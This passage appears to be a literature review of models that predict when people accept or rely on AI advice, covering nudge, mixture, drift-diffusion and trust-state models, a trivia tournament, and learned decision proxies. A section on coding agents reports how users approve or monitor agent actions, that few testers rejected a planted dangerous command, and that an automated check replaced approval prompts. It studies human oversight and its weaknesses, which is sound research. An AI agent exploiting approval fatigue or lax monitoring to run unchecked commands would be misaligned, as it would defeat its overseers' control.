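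For example, a patient might have two features, scaled to 0.6 and 0.5, to which a person gives weights of 2 and −2.8. The weighted sum is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so she estimates a 45% chance of diabetes. The AI then predicts diabetes with 90% confidence. If **d** is (0.5, 0.2), the sum rises by 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.36, so her estimate rises to 54% and her answer changes to diabetes.

The framework also covers other kinds of help. When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, the model uses one version of **d** for advice that confirms their answer and another for advice that contradicts it. When the AI only highlights important features, a single parameter describes how far attention shifts to those features.

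Li and colleagues had 202 participants judge 30 patients each. They estimated a typical range of weights from the 53 participants who worked alone, then used half of each remaining participant's decisions to fit the effect of the AI on that person. The table shows how well the models predicted the other half, measured by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave higher probabilities to what people actually did. A model that gave every answer a probability of 50% would score 0.693.

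| | AI's answer shown at once | Person decides first | Only an explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nudge model** | 0.435 | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| **Logistic regression** | 0.522 | 0.446 | 0.549 |
| **Model of Wang and colleagues** | 0.573 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The nudge model performed clearly best when people saw the AI's answer at once. It also had a head start over the logistic regression, because it had already been fitted to data from the 53 unaided people, while the regression was fitted to about 15 decisions from each person. The nudge model's lead grew when the researchers reduced the number of training decisions, as one would expect if much of the lead came from this head start.

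The model by Wang and colleagues had matched the regression on loans, but it did worse than the regression on this new task.

Better predictions don't establish that advice makes people reweigh the evidence, because a person who leaned towards the AI's answer by a fixed amount would make many of the same choices. The formula also multiplies the AI's influence by the patient's features, so advice has more effect on decisions about patients with high values than about those with low ones, and none when the features are all zero. This is odd, because people have no obvious reason to rely less on an AI when a patient is young and thin.

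Li and colleagues used the fitted effects to compare people by their scores on a short test of reflective thinking. The AI's immediate answers influenced the highest scorers more than the rest. Highlighted features influenced the lowest scorers more than those in the middle. The researchers suggest that reflective people noticed how good the AI was. It was right 87% of the time, although nobody received feedback during the 30 judgements.

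### A mixture of types

Fitting a separate effect for each person requires data on that person. *Mix and Match* (Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the population as a mixture of a few types. Each type has its own way of judging cases alone, perceived penalty for errors (β) and sensitivity to utility (δ). A decision-maker averages her confidence in the AI's answer with the AI's own confidence, then applies the utility formula and the logistic choice rule.

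The researchers don't know which type produced a decision, so the fitting alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each type is to have made each decision, and the second adjusts the types to fit the decisions now attributed to them. Lu and colleagues tried two to six types and used a criterion that penalises complexity to choose the number. They found three types in the loan data from Wang and colleagues.

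| | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated share** | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| **Perceived penalty (β)** | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| **Sensitivity (δ)** | 3.24 | 4.73 | 7.25 |
| **Accepts at 60% average confidence** | 72% | 81% | 92% |
| **Accepts at 40% average confidence** | 28% | 19% | 8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the utility formula with the fitted values. The first type accepts more often than the other two when average confidence is below 50%, which is why Lu and colleagues describe it as more trusting. But it also accepts less often when confidence is above 50%, so it is better described as less consistent. All three types accept half the time at 50%, so none has a general liking for or aversion to AI.

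Lu and colleagues also report that types who perceive a higher penalty are more sensitive to utility, and suggest that people who dislike errors think more carefully. Choices can't show this because the difference between the two utilities is (1 + β)(2*p* − 1), so the logistic rule depends only on δ(1 + β). Doubling that quantity by raising the penalty or the sensitivity gives identical predictions. Wang and colleagues avoided this particular problem by using the penalty they had set.

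The name "types of decision-maker" is also slightly misleading, because the model assigns types to decisions, and one person's decisions can have different types. It predicts a new decision from the types assigned to decisions about similar cases, not from the person's earlier decisions. A type may therefore reflect a kind of loan as much as a kind of person.

On the loan data, the mixture scored 0.491 (lower is better), against 0.515 for logistic regression and 0.542 for a utility model based on that of Wang and colleagues. On a task of guessing people's incomes, the mixture scored 0.656, a small neural network 0.704, the utility model 0.784 and logistic regression 0.889. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the utility model uses only a distorted probability and omits the adjustments for the person's own judgement that had made the original competitive. They also report that the mixture did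 best on the diabetes task, but the loan and income results are a safer guide, because five of the six diabetes scores match scores in *Decoding AI's Nudge* to the last digit, and two of those five are given for different models in the two papers.

Perhaps most usefully, the mixture can estimate unaided decisions from aided ones. Lu and colleagues compared its estimates with the answers of people who had judged loans and patients without AI advice. The mixture was almost as accurate as a model trained on such answers, and more accurate when that model had little training data. But the AI bases its advice on the same features that people see. If participants predict default whenever the interest rate is high, they may be using the interest rate themselves or following an AI that uses it. The mixture separates these two possibilities by assuming a particular form for each, while the control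 trials of Tejeda and colleagues provide direct evidence of unaided decisions.

### Using response times

Two people can make the same choices for different reasons, one because she has a strong preference and the other because she thinks for a long time. Evidence-accumulation models use response times to distinguish these reasons. In the best-known one, the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two boundaries, each corresponding to a choice. The drift rate *v* is the average speed and direction of the build-up. The boundary separation *a* measures caution, the starting point measures bias before any evidence arrives, and a further parameter covers the time spent reading and moving the hand.

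If evidence starts halfway between the boundaries, and the fluctuations have a standard size of 1, the probability of reaching the upper boundary is

1 / (1 + e^(−*av*)).

This is the logistic choice rule with the product of caution (*a*) and drift (*v*) in place of sensitivity times the difference in utility. Someone with *a* = 1 and *v* = 2 and someone with *a* = 2 and *v* = 1 both choose the upper option 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.19 seconds on average to decide and the second takes 0.76. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* gives the general reason for analysing speed and accuracy together, which is that separate analyses can't show whether someone slow and accurate is better at the task than someone fast and less accurate.

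Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, applied the model to the choice between an AI and a human for guidance. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 imagined situations, some factual and some social. The students moved a slider towards the AI on the left or the human on the right. The estimated drift was −1.26 for factual situations (towards the AI) and 0.70 for social ones (towards the human). The starting point was almost neutral, at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

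The researchers conclude that the students' preferences came from how they processed evidence about each situation and not from an initial bias. However, their model allowed only drift and caution to vary between situations and gave them all the same starting point, so the fit could not have shown that the difference came from bias. The AI was also always on the left of the screen, so a preference for one side would look like a preference for one of the sources.

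Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also cite an average correlation of 0.74 between drift and the slider's position as support. But they estimated drift from choices recorded with the same slider, so we would expect a strong correlation. The situations were also imaginary, and the students received no advice and never learned whether their choices were good.

Other accumulation models deal with advice that people have already seen. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* explains one kind, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach its boundary is chosen. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* used such a model in two experiments comparing advice from an AI with advice from humans. In the second, the probability that evidence built up faster for AI advice than for human advice was 51%, close to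 the 50% that would indicate no difference. The first experiment gave a similar result.

Strickland and colleagues developed a related model of how automated aids affect decisions, such as those of air traffic controllers warned about aircraft on conflicting paths. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* provides code for this model and combines it with a model of another mental process.

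### What each model can identify

The six models use different sources of information about unaided decisions, and the source largely determines which conclusions about reliance a model can support. The table lists these sources and the choices used to test each model's predictions.

| Model | Source of unaided decisions | What it can't separate | Test of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues** | A model of other people's answers | Distorting probabilities and discounting them | New people |
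| **Tejeda and colleagues** | Trials without the AI | Following wrong advice and making the same mistake alone | New trials, same people |
| **Vodrahalli and colleagues** | First answers | Ignoring advice and having no room to move | None, only refitting |
| **Li and colleagues** | A model of other people's answers, or first answers | Reweighing the facts and leaning towards the AI | New cases, same people |
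| **Lu and colleagues** | Inferred from aided decisions | Fear of errors and sensitivity to utility | New decisions, chosen at random |
| **Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas** | None, as people chose between sources | Initial bias and the effect of the situation | None reported |

Predicting what new people will choose is harder than predicting how people whose behaviour a model has already seen will choose in new cases. A hospital that has just hired a radiologist needs predictions for a new person, and only Wang and colleagues clearly tested these. Lu and colleagues split decisions at random, which can put the same person's choices in both the training data and the test data.

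So far, researchers testing these models on new tasks have estimated the parameters again. This shows whether a model's structure suits more than one task, but not whether its parameters carry over. A developer needs parameters that carry over to predict reliance on a new tool before anyone has used it. None of the six models describes how a person's reliance changes during an experiment. Hidden Markov models of trust do, by representing people as moving between states of higher and lower trust.

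None of the six studies used a model fitted to people's choices about one AI to predict how they would treat another. The data from Tejeda and colleagues come closest to allowing this, since they cover three AIs of different accuracy. But their model estimates separate switching probabilities for each AI, so it makes no prediction about how people would treat a fourth.

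## How the choice changes with repeated use

A radiologist who has just learned that the AI missed a fracture may read the next few scans herself, even if she accepted its findings all morning. To predict her next choice, a model has to include some record of her past experience with the AI.

### A hidden state of trust

Before their work on nudges, Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built such a record into a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that a person is always in one of a few trust states. Researchers can't observe the state, which may change from one case to the next. Three probabilities define the model:

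Start: P(*z*₁ = *k* | *x*₁, *o*)

Change: P(*z*ₜ = *k*′ | *z*ₜ₋₁ = *k*, *x*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

Choice: P(accept | *z*ₜ = *k*, *x*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

For case *t*, *z*ₜ is the state and *x*ₜ is the case's features and stakes. The person's background is *o*. The event *e*ₜ₋₁ is whether the person accepted the advice on the previous case and whether that advice was correct. All three probabilities come from logistic regressions.

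Suppose there are three states, in which the radiologist accepts the AI's finding 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. She is in the middle state and accepts a finding that turns out to be wrong. If she now has a 30% chance of being in the low state, 60% of being in the middle one and 10% of being in the high one, she will accept the next finding with probability

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.66.

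If a user rejects the AI's help, the probability that she is in the low state rises from 30% to 44% by Bayes' rule, because people in that state reject help more often. A developer could therefore estimate her state more accurately as she makes more choices, and use the estimate to change what the AI shows her.

Li and colleagues estimate the parameters as for other choice models, except that they add up the probability of a person's choices *d* over every possible sequence of states:

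Σ P(*z*₁) × ∏ P(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) × ∏ P(*d*ₜ | *z*ₜ).

The data came from 245 online workers. Each read short profiles of 20 people and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with an AI's answer to help. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. Participants gained 10 points for a correct decision, while for an error some lost 5 points and others lost 20. They learned the right answer after every profile. A model with three states fitted the data best.

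Li and colleagues tested the model on participants they had left out of the fitting. It predicted individual choices better than logistic regression, two machine-learning methods and a utility model based on that of Wang and colleagues. It also beat a model that updates trust with an explicit formula, moving it part of the way towards the latest experience, a running average of past trust and a level set by the person's background. The formula-based model sometimes did as well at predicting how many people would accept the AI's answer on each of the 20 cases, but was significantly worse at predicting which people would accept it.

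The hidden Markov model's better predictions show that a longer history helps. Li and colleagues also take them as evidence that an emotion, trust, guides reliance alongside any weighing of costs and benefits, but the comparison doesn't establish that. The logistic regression used only what had happened on the previous case. The utility model estimated the AI's accuracy from its past record but, like the version that Lu and colleagues tested, left out the person's own view of the case. The hidden state could just as well be a belief about the AI's accuracy, since reported beliefs often stay the same for a while and then jump, as states do. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that 67.3% of the belief changes in its delegation experiment were exactly zero.

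People also moved between the fitted states in ways that are odd if the states represent levels of trust. Li and colleagues ranked the states by how often people in each one accepted advice. People in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice, as one would expect. But people in the low state were also more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice, by 19 points.

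The states may partly reflect the profiles rather than people's trust in the AI. "Accepting" here again only means agreeing with the AI, and the model lets a person's state depend on the profile they are judging. Some profiles are so easy that people agree with the AI about them whatever they think of it. When Li and colleagues removed the profile's features and the stakes from the choice equation, predictions were almost as accurate. They conclude that these factors affect reliance through trust, but the same result would appear if the state reflected how easy the profile was.

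### Muting an AI teammate

Gor and colleagues ran a trivia tournament and recorded how people's reliance on AIs changed in games they wanted to win. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Entrants to an open competition built the 16 AI agents, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. The agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. Each team chose two agents as teammates, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

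Delegation took place on "tossup" questions. A moderator read out clues that became easier, and any player or AI could buzz in with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost 5 and barred the whole team from answering. The AIs buzzed on their own, but a team could mute an AI between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues count the 387 recorded responses to tossups as delegation decisions. Teams muted an AI about 150 times.

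An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning.

Gor and colleagues estimated what each team would have scored on the tossups if its AIs had stayed active. By this estimate, muting helped eight of the nine teams, which got 79% of the gain they could have made if they had known in advance how every AI would answer. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too much.

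These estimates depend on a guess about what the humans would have done. When an AI buzzes early and gets the answer wrong, nobody knows whether a human teammate would have got it right. AI buzzes were wrong 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for humans, so an average AI buzz was worth at least 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5 = 5.6 points. Muting a typical AI therefore helps the team only if the humans would often have answered those questions correctly themselves.

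Teams muted an AI too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. Much of the lateness was unavoidable, because the best time to mute an AI that will lose points all game is before the first question, and a team has to see some errors before it knows which AI that is. The 73% therefore doesn't show that teams trusted the AIs more than the evidence justified.

When teams muted too early, they were 9.8 questions early on average, perhaps because they overreacted to a few early mistakes. Gor and colleagues also state that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. Teams muted too early in 18% of cases, so the overall average could be at most 0.18 × 9.8 = 1.8 questions early, and the late cases would reduce it further.

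Teams could adopt an AI's answer on three-part bonus questions, which they earned by answering a tossup correctly. For each part, the players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Muted AIs still made suggestions here, so a team could consult an AI it had refused to let act alone. Across 1,440 of these decisions, 42.8% of the teams' initial answers and 81.7% of their final answers were right.

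The table gives the rates of underreliance and overreliance with the number of cases behind each.

| | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Underreliance: team wrong, correct answer available from an AI, team keeps its answer** | 998 | 3.9% |
| One AI repeated the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| Neither AI repeated it | 967 | 2.0% |
| **Overreliance: team right, but switches to a wrong AI answer** | 666 | 1.7% |
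| At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 0.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 12.9% |

A team's first answer is either right or wrong, so the 998 and 666 cases should add up to no more than 1,440. They add up to 1,664, and Gor and colleagues don't explain why. Many of the 666 cases also had no wrong suggestion to follow. The two AIs agreed with each other in 421 of them and could have contradicted the team in at most 62 of those, so both AIs confirmed a correct answer in at least 359. The 12.9% figure is a better guide to how teams resisted wrong advice, though it represents only eight errors.

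Underreliance was rare mainly because teams were often unsure of their first answer. They missed 1.1% of 820 chances to adopt a correct one when unsure, compared with 16.9% of 178 chances when confident.

About half of the missed chances (20 of 39) came from the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping an answer that one AI supports is usually sensible. Their counts imply at least 183 cases in which the team was right and only one AI agreed. If teams had always kept their answer when the AIs were split this way, they would have been right about six times as often as wrong. The 64.5% miss rate (20 of 31) is also imprecise, since with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%.

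Teams seem to have learned which AI to believe. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. But some of this gain may have other causes, because every round had a new theme, teams could choose different AIs, and the playoffs removed the losing teams.

### From approving each step to monitoring

With a coding agent, the user makes many small decisions to delegate instead of one. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user to approve these actions. Users could switch to full auto-approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

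Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

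If turns get longer, users can interrupt a larger share of them without monitoring the agent more closely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one prompt from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, while one from an expert set off about twelve. The paper defines expertise as knowledge of the task's subject, not number of sessions, but if the same difference held between new and experienced users, interruptions would fall from about 1% of actions for new users to 0.75% for experienced ones. In 7% of the interruptions Anthropic analysed, users stopped the agent because they had received enough help to continue on their own, not to correct it.

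*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 57% described something like monitoring, in which they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when the agent asked for permission. Even among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Checking the code afterwards doesn't replace checking the actions, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

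Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate for permission prompts could mean that people click without reading, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", or that nearly all the commands are harmless. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which approval is clearly wrong.

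Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share who rejected it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that attention fades. But people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline may reflect who was still being tested at that point. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose and may have been less careful than ordinary users, so the 13.6% is weak evidence of how many dangerous commands people catch at work.

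Anthropic used the experiment to support a change to Claude Code. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Claude Code now uses this check by default instead of asking the user. Users who keep this default delegate the approvals as well as the work.

### What field data can show

Records of real use cover far more people than an experiment can, and the outcomes affect those people's own work. But experienced users may differ from new ones because experience changed them or because some kinds of people are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

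This kind of self-selection is plausible in Anthropic's data. The figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. People also differ widely in how much autonomy they give an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, stable differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

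*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same 400 people over time as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by humans fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

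Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers checked less carefully over time. They point out that the reviewers who began to approve more also commented less. But reviewers also have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong, so better code would produce the same pattern. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

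They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time by including both in a regression. The average coefficient was 0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date, which they take to mean that the date hardly matters. But the date is measured in days, so its effect over 100 days would be −0.7, which is not small. Experience and the date also rise together for every reviewer, which makes their effects hard to separate.

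Improving models also make the Claude Code data harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have trusted the agent more, or it may have given them fewer reasons to step in. Anthropic also found that between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

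The tasks also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of an average session's work rose by 27%. People may therefore have interrupted more because they had begun to attempt harder tasks.

Whether users approve each step may reflect the default setting rather than a preference. When manual approval was the default, a new user who approved every step may have been cautious or may not have found the setting. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the automated check, so a new user who never approves a step may also just be keeping the default. Comparing approval rates from before and after that date is therefore a poor way to measure trust. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners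 and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals by the same person as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

A change of default can still be informative if it reaches some users before others. Enterprise customers, for example, initially had to opt in to the automated check. Suppose their oversight habits stayed the same while other users' habits changed in the same weeks. The new default would then be a more likely cause than a new model, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

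A randomised trial can separate the effects of experience more directly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects to measure. Suppose that at the end of a year, radiologists who have never had an AI read 80% of scans correctly, those given one for the first time that day read 88% correctly, those who have had one all year 85%, and those who have just lost it after a year 76%.

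| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | First use against never having had the AI | +8 points |
| **Habituation** | A year of use against first use | −3 points |
| **Global** | A year of use against never having had the AI | +5 points |
| **Skilling** | Losing the AI after a year against never having had it | −4 points |

A trial that only compared radiologists with and without the AI would show the 5-point gain, but not that the benefit was shrinking or that the radiologists had become worse at reading scans alone. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

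One proposed design gives some people the AI throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. Researchers can then compare people with different amounts of experience on the same date, without letting them choose how much they get. The design assumes that the AI stays the same, so a company studying a coding agent this way would have to keep everyone in the trial on one version of the model.

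## Learned stand-ins for a person's decisions

A learned decision proxy is a model trained to predict what a person would decide without an AI, or whether they would rely on it. Researchers use proxies alongside trials because proxies are faster. A year-long trial can show how radiologists' reliance on an AI changes, but the developer may have replaced the AI by the time the trial ends. Proxies can also estimate a person's unaided decision, which nobody can observe once that person has seen the AI's advice.

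A proxy only has to predict a person's decision, while researchers usually want a choice model to also describe how the person reaches it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) draw this distinction in *Rules or Weights?*, where their cognitive model predicted people's guesses about an AI's output better than simple proxies did. Depending on the field, papers call these stand-ins decision proxies, discretion models, algorithmic agents, user simulators or user proxies. They fall into four kinds.

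| What the proxy predicts | Inputs | Training data | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The unaided decision** | Features of the case | The person's earlier unaided decisions | New cases, same people |
| **Acceptance of advice** | The person's confidence and the AI's, or details of the suggestion | Past acceptances and rejections | Simulated people or old records |
| **Where people expect an AI to succeed** | Two questions, and whether the AI got one of them right | People's stated beliefs | New pairs of questions |
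| **Any choice a user might make** | A written description of the situation | General text | Results from human studies |

### What a proxy has to get right

A proxy can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose people adopt 50% of an AI's suggestions when it gives no explanation and 60% when it does. One proxy predicts 70% and 80%. Both figures are 20 points too high, but a developer who only wants to know whether explanations increase adoption gets the right answer. Another proxy predicts 55% in both cases. Its figures are only five points off, but the developer would wrongly conclude from them that explanations make no difference.

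Researchers can check whether a proxy predicts choices outside its training data, preferably by new people, better than always guessing the most common choice. They can also check whether it preserves the differences between conditions, which matters most when developers use it to compare designs, and whether it still works when the AI changes.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) was an early attempt to check differences between conditions. It gave an algorithm the same explanations people would see and tested whether the algorithm did well with the ones that helped people. In its new user studies, 20 people tried each kind of explanation and answered 15 test questions. With so few answers, a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two explanations could be chance, so the comparison could confirm only large effects.

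### Estimating whether a person would be right

To decide whether a radiologist should trust herself or the AI on a scan, a system needs to estimate how likely each is to be right. The AI can output a confidence score, but people's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates a person's "correctness likelihood" from how they would decide similar cases.

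Their participants read short profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

1. The participant judges 20 profiles without the AI.
2. Software fits a decision tree to these answers and turns it into if-then rules, such as a rule that combines age and occupation.
3. The participant corrects any rules that don't match how they decide.
4. For a new profile, the system finds the ten most similar profiles in a dataset of real incomes, applies the rules to them and checks how often the rules give the right answer.

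More similar profiles count for more. If *r* is 1 when the rules are right about a profile and 0 when they are wrong, and *d* is its distance from the new profile, the estimate is the average over the ten profiles of

*wr* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = 2/(2 + *d*).

If the rules are right about eight of ten identical profiles, the estimate is 0.80. If all ten are instead at a distance of 2, each has a weight of one half and the estimate falls to 0.65. The formula does not discount the AI's confidence in the same way. An AI that is 70% confident would therefore rank below the person in the first case and above her in the second, even though her rules were right equally often in both. The discount matters little in a large dataset with many close matches, but it could put people at a disadvantage on unusual cases.

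In a preliminary study with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 80.7% of participants' answers to 20 new profiles. The uncorrected rules predicted 77.5%, so the corrections added little, if anything. People with higher average estimates also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.48), but this shows only that the method can tell stronger participants from weaker ones. To be useful, it must also identify which cases each person will get right. When only the person or only the AI was right about a profile, the method picked the correct one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that chose the AI whenever the AI's confidence exceeded 70%.

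Ma and colleagues then ran an experiment that 293 people completed, and analysed the data from 289 of them. Each participant judged 20 profiles alone and corrected their rules, then judged another 20 in one of five conditions. The AI was right on 70% of the profiles.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 72.1% |
| **The AI's answer and confidence** | 72.0% |
| **The AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right** | 75.8% |
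| **The AI's answer, but only after their own if the estimate favoured them** | 76.7% |
| **The AI's explanation, with its answer hidden if the estimate favoured them** | 75.4% |

All three uses of the estimates raised accuracy by three to five points compared with showing people the AI's confidence. The gain was statistically significant for the group that sometimes decided first (p = 0.027) and less certain for the other two (p = 0.078 for each). Accuracy rose mostly because people followed wrong advice less often.

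The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the estimates. Making people decide first, or hiding the AI's answer, could reduce overreliance on any set of cases, and the experiment didn't test either method on randomly chosen profiles. The most direct evidence comes from the group that saw the two estimates, but only 19 of its 59 members said they followed whichever side had the higher estimate, and 15 said they ignored the estimates.

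The method also depends on people deciding by rules that a few features can express, but Ma and colleagues note that some people decide by intuition. A radiologist's decisions about an image would be harder to model than the decisions of someone reading a profile with five facts.

### Predicting whether a person will accept advice

Even when the AI is more likely to be right, its advice helps only if the person accepts it. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) train a model of whether the person will accept advice and use it to decide when an AI should offer any. The person first makes her own decision and states her confidence. The model uses her confidence and the AI's to predict the probability that she will accept advice that contradicts her decision. It learns from a trial period in which she sees an ordinary AI's advice on cases with no real consequences.

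In a yes-or-no decision, contradicting advice is right exactly when the person is wrong. If she is wrong with probability *q* and would accept the advice with probability *p*, and every error costs 1, her expected loss without advice is *q*. With advice it is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the time she spends weighing the disagreement. The AI should therefore advise only when

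*p*(2*q* − 1) > *c*.

Suppose the radiologist reports no tumour, the AI estimates an 80% chance of a tumour, and *c* is 0.1. If she accepts such advice half the time, the advice reduces her expected loss from 0.80 to 0.60. If she is so sure of herself that she accepts it only 10% of the time, her expected loss rises to 0.84, so the AI should withhold the advice even though it is probably right. This result follows from treating all errors as equally bad. If missing a tumour is a loss of 10 and a false alarm is a loss of 1, the same advice, still accepted 10% of the time, reduces her expected loss from 8 to 7.32, and the AI should give it.

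Wolczynski and colleagues built an adviser called TeamRules on this principle. It learns a set of rules that would have reduced the total loss on past cases, given the person's mistakes and readiness to accept advice. They tested it on simulated experts, using data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. For comparison, they trained an AI only to be accurate and had it advise on every case. That AI sometimes made the experts' results worse than when they decided alone, even when it was more accurate than they were. TeamRules improved results or left them about the same. In one heart-disease simulation, TeamRules could help an expert who was right 83% of the time, although the AI trained for accuracy was right only 78% of the time.

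The tests used simulated experts instead of real people. These experts accepted advice according to their own confidence and the AI's, the same two inputs the proxy uses, so the proxy had the right form from the start. The results show that the adviser works if people behave this way, but the tests did not examine whether they do.

Another weakness of the rule is that it estimates *q* with a classifier that uses the data about the case but not the person's answer. If the data suggest an 80% chance of a tumour, but a radiologist who is right 90% of the time finds none on the scan, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 31%, provided her errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The advice would then do more harm than good. Training partly compensates for this, because it favours rules that correct the person's past mistakes.

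Programming tools collect much more data on acceptance, since a programmer may accept or reject many suggestions a day. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used records from 535 programmers to predict whether a programmer would accept each suggestion. Replaying the records showed that a filter could have hidden a significant fraction of the suggestions that programmers rejected. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a personalised filter that also considers the programmer's habits and the project.

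These filters predict acceptance, which can differ from usefulness. A programmer may accept a suggestion that finishes an obvious line but saves her only two keystrokes, and reject a long one that would have solved her problem after a small correction. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance as a reward when choosing what to show can lower the quality of the suggestions. TeamRules avoids this problem in principle, because its formula rewards correct decisions and uses acceptance only to estimate how likely advice is to change a decision.

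### Predicting when users take over

When an AI agent acts on its own, users show that they have stopped relying on it by taking over. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an AI that clicks and types in a web browser. They then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in, based on the current page, the steps so far and the agent's proposed action.

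Their best model, a version of Google's Gemma trained on these records, correctly predicted whether the user would step in at 85.3% of the steps in the test data. Always predicting that the user would not step in would have been right just as often, because users stepped in at only 37 of the 251 steps. The published scores imply that the model caught 8 of those 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms, so it was right half the time when it predicted an intervention.

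Guo and colleagues report that training improved predictions by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained versions of the same models. Untrained Gemma predicted interventions at almost every step, so it was right on only 23.9% of steps. Without training on the records, Claude 4 Sonnet scored nearly as well as a trained model at predicting the right moment (0.293 against 0.303), and much stronger models have come out since.

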